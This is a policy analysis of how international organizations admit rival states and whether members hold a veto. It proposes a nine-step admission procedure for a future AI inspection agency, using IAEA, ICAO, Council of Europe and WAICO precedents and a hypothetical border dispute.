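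Armenia and Azerbaijan had both promised the Council of Europe that they would settle the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict peacefully. They fought a war over the region in 2020, and in September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of it by force, after which more than 100,000 Armenians fled. The following January, the Council's parliamentary assembly refused to accept Azerbaijan's delegation. Membership let each state sue the other in the European Court of Human Rights. But by admitting both at once, without first requiring them to keep their promise, the Council gave up its easiest chance to enforce it.

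Admitting rivals at the same time matters more in an organization that decides by consensus, because a rival admitted first could veto the other. India and Pakistan joined the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation on the same day in June 2017, so neither could block the other's entry. Both could still block later applicants, and in 2025 India reportedly blocked Azerbaijan, a partner of Pakistan, while Pakistan reportedly blocked Armenia, a partner of India.

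### What each device needs from the treaty

| Device | What the treaty must allow | When a state can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-application | Two members may leave the treaty unapplied between themselves, and no single member can block admission | Once, when one of the two joins |
| Objection to accession | States join without a vote, and others have a deadline to object | In the Apostille Convention, within six months, and only against newcomers |
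| Neutral name or status | Membership is open to governments that others do not recognise as states | Before admission, though later documents can reopen the question |
| Simultaneous entry | No special clause, but enough votes for both applicants | Only while both are outside |

Simultaneous entry is the easiest option to arrange under an existing treaty, but it can't help Cyprus join the OECD because Turkey is already a member. Non-application could in principle, but the OECD's members would have to write a rule allowing it, and Turkey would have to agree to give up its veto.

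The first two devices also depend on what kind of duties the treaty creates. A useful test comes from the 1951 declaration on Czechoslovakia, which let two countries suspend their GATT obligations to each other without changing what either owed to anyone else. The recognition of documents passes this test, and so do tariffs, because a country can charge one rate on Czechoslovak glass and another on French glass.

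Opting out towards a single member doesn't work when a duty is owed to all members. A state that promises to cut its emissions or destroy its chemical weapons can't keep that promise to some members and not others. An opt-out would either change nothing or weaken the promise for everyone. NATO's guarantee, for example, would have weakened if Turkey had agreed to admit Sweden but declined to defend it.

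This problem has already arisen under human rights treaties. Palestine joined the UN convention against racial discrimination in 2014, and Israel declared that it had no treaty relations with Palestine. Palestine filed a complaint against Israel in 2018. In December 2019 the committee that monitors the convention decided it could hear the complaint despite Israel's declaration, reasoning that human rights treaties are not exchanges of promises between pairs of states. Several members dissented, and their view has some support in the general law of treaties.

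Many organizations create both kinds of duty, and an opt-out can then cover only the duties that two states owe each other. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, Turkey might accept Cyprus as a member but withhold its own reports of refused export licences. Cyprus would still receive reports from Japan and Britain. This would require separate access to the shared records, and Turkey would have to trust the other members not to pass its reports on.

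Similarly, a state under arms inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency must admit inspectors but may refuse particular individuals, so it can keep out a hostile country's nationals without escaping inspection. States can abuse this right. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, and the agency said this seriously affected its work.

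## An admission procedure for an AI agency

No international agency can yet inspect AI developers or stop them from training a model, so nobody knows how members of such an agency would treat applicants. The only evidence is indirect. Governments have written admission rules for the nuclear and aviation agencies that proposals for an AI agency often take as models, and more recently for two agreements on AI. The procedure below is inferred from those rules and from the disputes already described, and no organization has tried it as a whole.

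### Rules that governments have already written

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, let its first members in without a vote. Under Article IV of its statute, UN members that signed it within ninety days and then ratified it became initial members. Any later applicant needs a recommendation from the Board of Governors and then approval by the General Conference, which includes every member and meets about once a year, according to the IAEA's note on the process.

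Admission needs only a simple majority in each organ. The statute, as reprinted in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), lists the Conference decisions that need a two-thirds majority, and admission is not among them. A member that wants to block an applicant therefore needs about half the votes on its side. However, the Conference can add to the two-thirds list by a simple majority, so members could make admission harder without amending the statute.

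The IAEA's test is whether the applicant is "able and willing" to carry out its obligations. Inspectors and lawyers can check whether a state is able, but its willingness has to be predicted, and a member with an unrelated grievance can dispute the prediction.

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel. Article 92 let the wartime allies and neutral states join without a vote. Under Article 93, other states needed four fifths of the votes in the Assembly and the consent of every state they had attacked in the war. A state could therefore veto only a country that had attacked it. Italy, Japan and West Germany had all joined by 1956.

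This veto went only to the states with the strongest grievances. But a victim did not have to give reasons, so it could ask for anything in return for its assent. A modern version covering later wars would give Georgia a veto over Russia's admission and Cyprus a veto over Turkey's, and an AI agency would face the same disputes.

ICAO's rules also leave some political judgements to the UN. Under an amendment that ICAO's members approved in 1947, a state automatically loses its membership if the UN General Assembly recommends barring its government from international agencies. The Assembly had made such a recommendation about Franco's Spain a few months earlier, but withdrew it in 1950, eleven years before the amendment took effect.

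The Council of Europe's AI convention, which commits its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, is stricter than either. Council members, the EU, and the eleven non-member states that helped draft the convention can sign it without anyone's consent. Under Article 31, any other state can join only if all the parties agree to invite it (Council of Europe, 2024).

The treaty office of the Council of Europe (2025) describes how this would work. The applicant usually sends a letter signed by its foreign minister. Before the request formally goes on the agenda, the secretariat consults every member of the organization, including those that have not joined the convention. A group of national representatives then examines the request, and the ministers' committee decides. None of these steps has a time limit, but the applicant has five years to act on an invitation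 before it lapses.

No state can apply until the convention enters into force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. Once the convention is in force, each party will be able to veto newcomers. Israel and Georgia have both signed. If they ratify, Israel could ask Indonesia for diplomatic relations, as it did at the OECD, and Georgia could refuse Kosovo, which it does not recognise.

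China has chosen a more open rule for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) describes its work as training, shared standards and joint research, and does not mention inspections. Membership is open to all states without criteria, and the Council approves applications.

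WAICO's Council decides by consensus, but if every effort to reach one fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. This rule probably applies to admissions too. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists 37 members. Under that rule, 13 members could block an applicant if all 37 voted, or nine could if only the required quorum of 25 voted.

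Georgia and Russia are both on the list, although they have no diplomatic relations. Georgia signed on 31 July, two weeks after Russia (Fudan University, 2026). It apparently did not need Russia's consent, because the Council was not yet deciding on applications.

| Body | What an outside state needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A simple majority of the Board, then of the Conference | About half the voters in either organ |
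| ICAO, under Article 93 | Four fifths of the Assembly, and the assent of any state it attacked in the war | One such state, or just over a fifth of the voters |
| Council of Europe AI convention | The consent of all parties | Any one party |
| WAICO | Consensus, or probably two thirds of those voting | Probably just over a third of the voters |

Two other groups have no treaty on AI. The Global Partnership on AI, which merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, expects newcomers to accept the OECD's principles on AI. Nine governments and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 to compare ways of testing models. Because the network is informal, an outsider has no legal right to a decision on whether it can join.

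### What proposals for an agency leave open

Published proposals for an AI agency usually describe its tasks in much more detail than its votes on membership. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023), for example, proposes that an international organization certify countries whose AI rules meet common standards. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made with AI. Officials would have definite standards to check an applicant against. But the import ban would make approval worth more to the applicant, so a member able to block a certificate could demand more for its consent.

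Other proposals name an existing body as a model, and drafters who copied the model would also get its admission rule. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most capable AI systems would probably need something like the IAEA, where a simple majority can admit a member. Some people would prefer a joint laboratory. One precedent is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France. ITER weights its partners' votes by their contributions, but all the partners must agree to admit a new member.

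A joint laboratory has more reason to be selective than an inspectorate, because its partners share costs and designs, and a poor choice of partner hurts them directly. An inspectorate works better the more states it covers, and a state outside it is a problem for everyone. An agency that did both jobs would benefit from two admission rules, an easy one for inspection and a harder one for joint research.

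### Taiwan and other likely disputes

Taiwan would probably be the hardest case, because China would oppose its membership but the agency might need its records. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that train the leading AI models, and the agency might count these chips from the moment of manufacture to find undeclared training projects.

Placing the agency within the UN system would make the problem worse. The 1971 UN resolution that gave China's seat to Beijing also expelled Taipei's representatives from "all the organizations related to it" (quoted by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, 2024). China and the United States disagree about whether the resolution also settled Taiwan's status. ICAO has let Taiwan attend its assembly only once since 1971, as a guest in 2013, although Taiwanese controllers manage some of the busiest airspace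 in East Asia.

The IAEA excluded Taiwan but kept inspecting its reactors under an agreement that includes the United States. An AI agency could do the same with Taiwan's chip factories. The agency would get the factories' records, but Taiwan would have to follow rules it had no vote on, and could stop cooperating if relations worsened.

A membership rule like the WTO's, which admits customs territories as well as states, would work better for Taiwan. The treaty could open membership to any authority that controls the licensing of chip factories and large data centres in its territory. China would have to accept this wording before it signed, and might ask, as it did at the GATT, that Taiwan use a neutral name and join after China. WAICO's rules are less open to Taiwan, because its Council can grant observer status to states and intergovernmental organizations, according to SESEC, and China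 regards Taiwan as neither.

Rivals such as India and Pakistan or Serbia and Kosovo would probably bring their disputes into the agency, and chip exports would add a new dispute. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so China might refuse to admit an American ally until it could buy more of them. That demand would be partly related to the agency's work on chips, but it would have nothing to do with whether the applicant met the admission criteria.

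### The steps

Founders can prevent some of these disputes by letting states sign the founding treaty before any member has a vote on newcomers. The IAEA allowed ninety days for signing, but two years would give governments more time to settle their internal arguments and give rivals a better chance to enter together. States that missed this period would go through the following procedure.

1. The applicant writes to the secretariat, which registers the application at once. Members don't vote on whether to consider it, so they could not repeat the American block on Iran at the WTO.

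2. The treaty sets five criteria and forbids refusal on any other ground. The applicant must accept the treaty, require developers by law to report large training runs, have an authority able to enforce that law, admit the agency's inspectors, and protect the confidential information it receives.

3. The secretariat has 180 days to check the criteria and publish its findings. If the applicant falls short, the secretariat names the change it must make, and the clock stops until it has done so.

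4. Members then have ninety days to object. Silence counts as consent, and no member can extend the deadline.

5. Each objection must be in writing. It has to name a criterion, give the facts, and describe what would satisfy the objector.

6. A panel of five has sixty days to decide whether each objection concerns the criterion it names. The secretariat draws the panel by lot from a standing list of lawyers and engineers, leaving out nationals of the countries involved. The panel strikes out irrelevant objections and irrelevant demands.

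7. If an objection survives, members vote within thirty days. The applicant gets in unless at least a third of all members vote no. If no objection survives, it gets in without a vote.

8. Any member may decline some duties towards the newcomer for three years at a time. It can refuse to exchange confidential reports or to receive the newcomer's officials. It can't refuse agency inspections or stop reporting to the secretariat.

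9. The newcomer ratifies. Existing members do not have to, so their parliaments get no further chance to block it.

The whole procedure takes at most 360 days, apart from any time the applicant needs to change its laws.

The fifth step deals with disguised objections. A government with an unrelated grievance can still complain about the applicant's secrecy law, but it has to say what change in the law would satisfy it. Once the applicant makes that change, the objection lapses. If governments only had to give reasons, an objection could continue indefinitely, because a government could replace each reason with another.

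The panel would answer a question that the International Court of Justice left to each government's good faith in 1948. Its task would be narrow, because it would not decide whether the applicant is trustworthy and would need no evidence about an objector's motives. But some objections would be borderline, and governments would certainly lobby over who was on the standing list.

The voting rule counts votes against the applicant as a share of all members, so absences and abstentions help the applicant, whereas under the WTO's written rule they hurt it. With a blocking threshold of one third, Kosovo would have joined both UNESCO and Interpol, where just over a quarter of all members voted against it. The threshold is still low enough to protect a sizeable minority, which seems right for an agency that would handle company secrets.

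The opt-out should carry a penalty, or governments will use it as a political gesture. FAO's *APHCA Agreement*, the treaty of a livestock commission in Asia, offers a suitable model. A member that objects to one of the commission's recommendations within ninety days need not follow it, but then cannot join any subsidiary body that carries it out. In the AI agency, a member that withheld confidential reports from a newcomer could lose its seat on the committee that manages the exchange of such reports.

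### A border dispute under both rules

Suppose the agency has 40 members, including a founder called Doran. Doran's neighbour Velia applies to join. Both claim a mountain valley that Velia's police control, and one of Velia's three large data centres is there. Doran wants the police to leave. Membership is again worth 100 to Velia, whose government would lose 120 by giving up the valley.

Under unanimity, Doran can say that it is studying the application. If it insists on the valley, the two cannot reach a deal, because Velia would lose more than it gained. If Doran would accept something divisible, such as a share of the valley's water, it can expect a concession worth 50. Until they reach a deal, the agency cannot inspect any of Velia's data centres, including the two far from the valley. Other members may press Doran to relent, or they may adopt its demand, as NATO's members did with Greece's.

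Under the procedure, the secretariat checks Velia's laws for 180 days and finds one gap: data centres that the army rents do not have to report training runs. Velia's parliament takes four months to change this. Doran then files three objections: that Velia's police occupy the valley, that Velia cannot open a data centre to inspectors on land it does not own, and that a Velian ministry once copied confidential files from a Doranian company.

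The panel strikes out the first objection because no criterion concerns borders. It keeps the second, which concerns the inspection criterion, but strikes out Doran's demand that Velia leave the valley. The two governments could agree that inspections there do not affect either country's claim, and identify the site by map coordinates, as Georgia and Russia did with their corridors. If Velia accepts this wording and Doran refuses it, the other members will at least see that inspection was not Doran's real concern.

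The third objection is relevant, and the facts are in dispute, so the members vote. Doran and five allies vote no, but blocking admission takes 14 votes. Velia joins about sixteen months after applying.

Doran then opts out of exchanging confidential reports with Velia. As with the trade opt-outs, this gives Doran much less to bargain with than a veto would.

Doran may be right about the valley, and the procedure takes away its best means of pressing the claim. Doran could still try mediation or a court, but Georgia had little success by other means before it used its veto against Russia. This is a real loss for small states with strong neighbours. The argument for accepting the loss is that an uninspected data centre may endanger every member, including Doran.

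The result would also be less certain if Doran made chips that other members needed. Doran would have to persuade 13 of them to join it, and it could offer them chips in return. Serbia had much less to offer when it found 49 partners at UNESCO.

Suppose finally that Velia had seized the valley by force the year before. It would still gain admission under closed criteria. Founders who could not accept this might borrow ICAO's rule and exclude any state that the UN General Assembly had recommended barring. Exclusion would then require the support of a broad majority of the world's governments, not just one angry neighbour. But members may have more reason to inspect an aggressor's data centres than anyone else's.

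### Evidence that a government cannot publish

Doran might know from an informant that Velia steals chip designs, but be unable to say so without exposing the informant. If the agency ignored unpublished evidence, it would sometimes admit a dangerous applicant. But any government can claim to have secrets, so accepting such evidence without checking it would restore the veto.

Governments sometimes share such evidence with an international body. At a closed session in February 1993, the IAEA's Board saw American satellite photographs of a North Korean nuclear site, and soon afterwards it demanded that North Korea let inspectors in. But secret evidence can be wrong. Ten years later the United States presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council, and much of it proved false.

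One compromise would let the panel hear secret evidence in private and, if it seemed credible, postpone the vote once for up to a year. The applicant would have to admit inspectors during that time. If they found nothing, the vote would go ahead. This would work for allegations of hidden data centres, which inspectors can visit, but much less well for allegations of espionage.

Governments have also lowered the stakes of membership by leaving military matters out. The Chicago Convention, as published in the United Nations Treaty Series, applies only to civil aircraft. WAICO covers only civilian AI, according to Magliveras, and Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. The line between civilian and military use is harder to draw for AI than for aircraft. An army can use the same model and data centre as a company, so an agency that left out everything with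 a military use would have little to inspect.

### What major powers would ask for

The United States or China might refuse to join an agency that did not give it a veto over new members. The agency would then have to accept a worse admission rule or go without a country that develops many of the most capable models. Weighting votes by computing power would not avoid the problem, because the United States alone has well over a third of the world's AI computing power.

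The IAEA's history suggests that a veto is not always necessary, since both the United States and the Soviet Union joined in 1957 without one. The statute instead reserves Board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The comparison is limited because joining the IAEA by itself changes less than joining an AI agency might. Most IAEA inspections depend on a separate agreement with each state.

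If the major powers insisted on a veto, the founders could make it expire. Suppose a major power can delay Velia's admission by two years but not block it, and both sides discount future gains at 15% a year. Membership that starts two years late is worth about 76 to Velia instead of 100. The two sides then bargain over the difference of 24, and the expected concession falls from 50 to 12. The founders would also have to forbid a second veto against the same applicant, or the expected concession would rise again.

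Members should also be able to use the veto only at the last step, so that it could not stop the secretariat's review, and they should have to give written reasons. Velia would then have changed its law on army data centres before any member blocked its admission. That would benefit the other members, although Velia would have made the change without knowing whether it would get in.

### Quarrels that move elsewhere

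Opt-outs could weaken the agency if many members used them. Forty members form 780 pairs, so if rivals opted out in 20 of them, 97% would still exchange reports. But those rivals might be the governments that most needed to warn each other about an accident. Urgent warnings should therefore go to the secretariat, which would pass them to every member, and opt-outs should not apply to them.

The Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, allows no reservations except one for federal states, so every party has nearly the same duties towards every other. The drawback is that a party hostile to an applicant has to choose between full cooperation and a veto. Some would probably accept an opt-out instead of a veto if they had one.

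A member that loses an admission vote may also try to block other decisions, most obviously the budget. IAEA budgets need a two-thirds majority, so no member can block one alone. An AI agency could adopt the same rule and add that last year's budget continues until members agree on a new one. It would still be vulnerable if a large member stopped paying.

Magliveras reports that WAICO spreads this risk by allowing contributions from companies and individuals, with the Council's approval. An inspectorate should not take money from companies it inspects. It could instead build up a reserve and suspend the votes of members that fall two years behind on their contributions, as UNESCO did with the United States.

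Majorities can misuse their power too. In September 1982, the year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the IAEA's General Conference narrowly rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States walked out and withheld its contributions until the agency confirmed in 1983 that Israel was still a full member. An AI agency could require a panel to review any attempt to exclude a member, using the same criteria as for admission.

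Doran could also abuse inspections by repeatedly demanding visits to Velia's data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand an inspection of another at short notice, but the Executive Council has twelve hours to block a frivolous or abusive request by a three-quarters majority. No state has requested such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Harassment may therefore be a smaller danger than governments' reluctance to accuse one another, so the AI agency's secretariat should be able to order inspections without a member's request.
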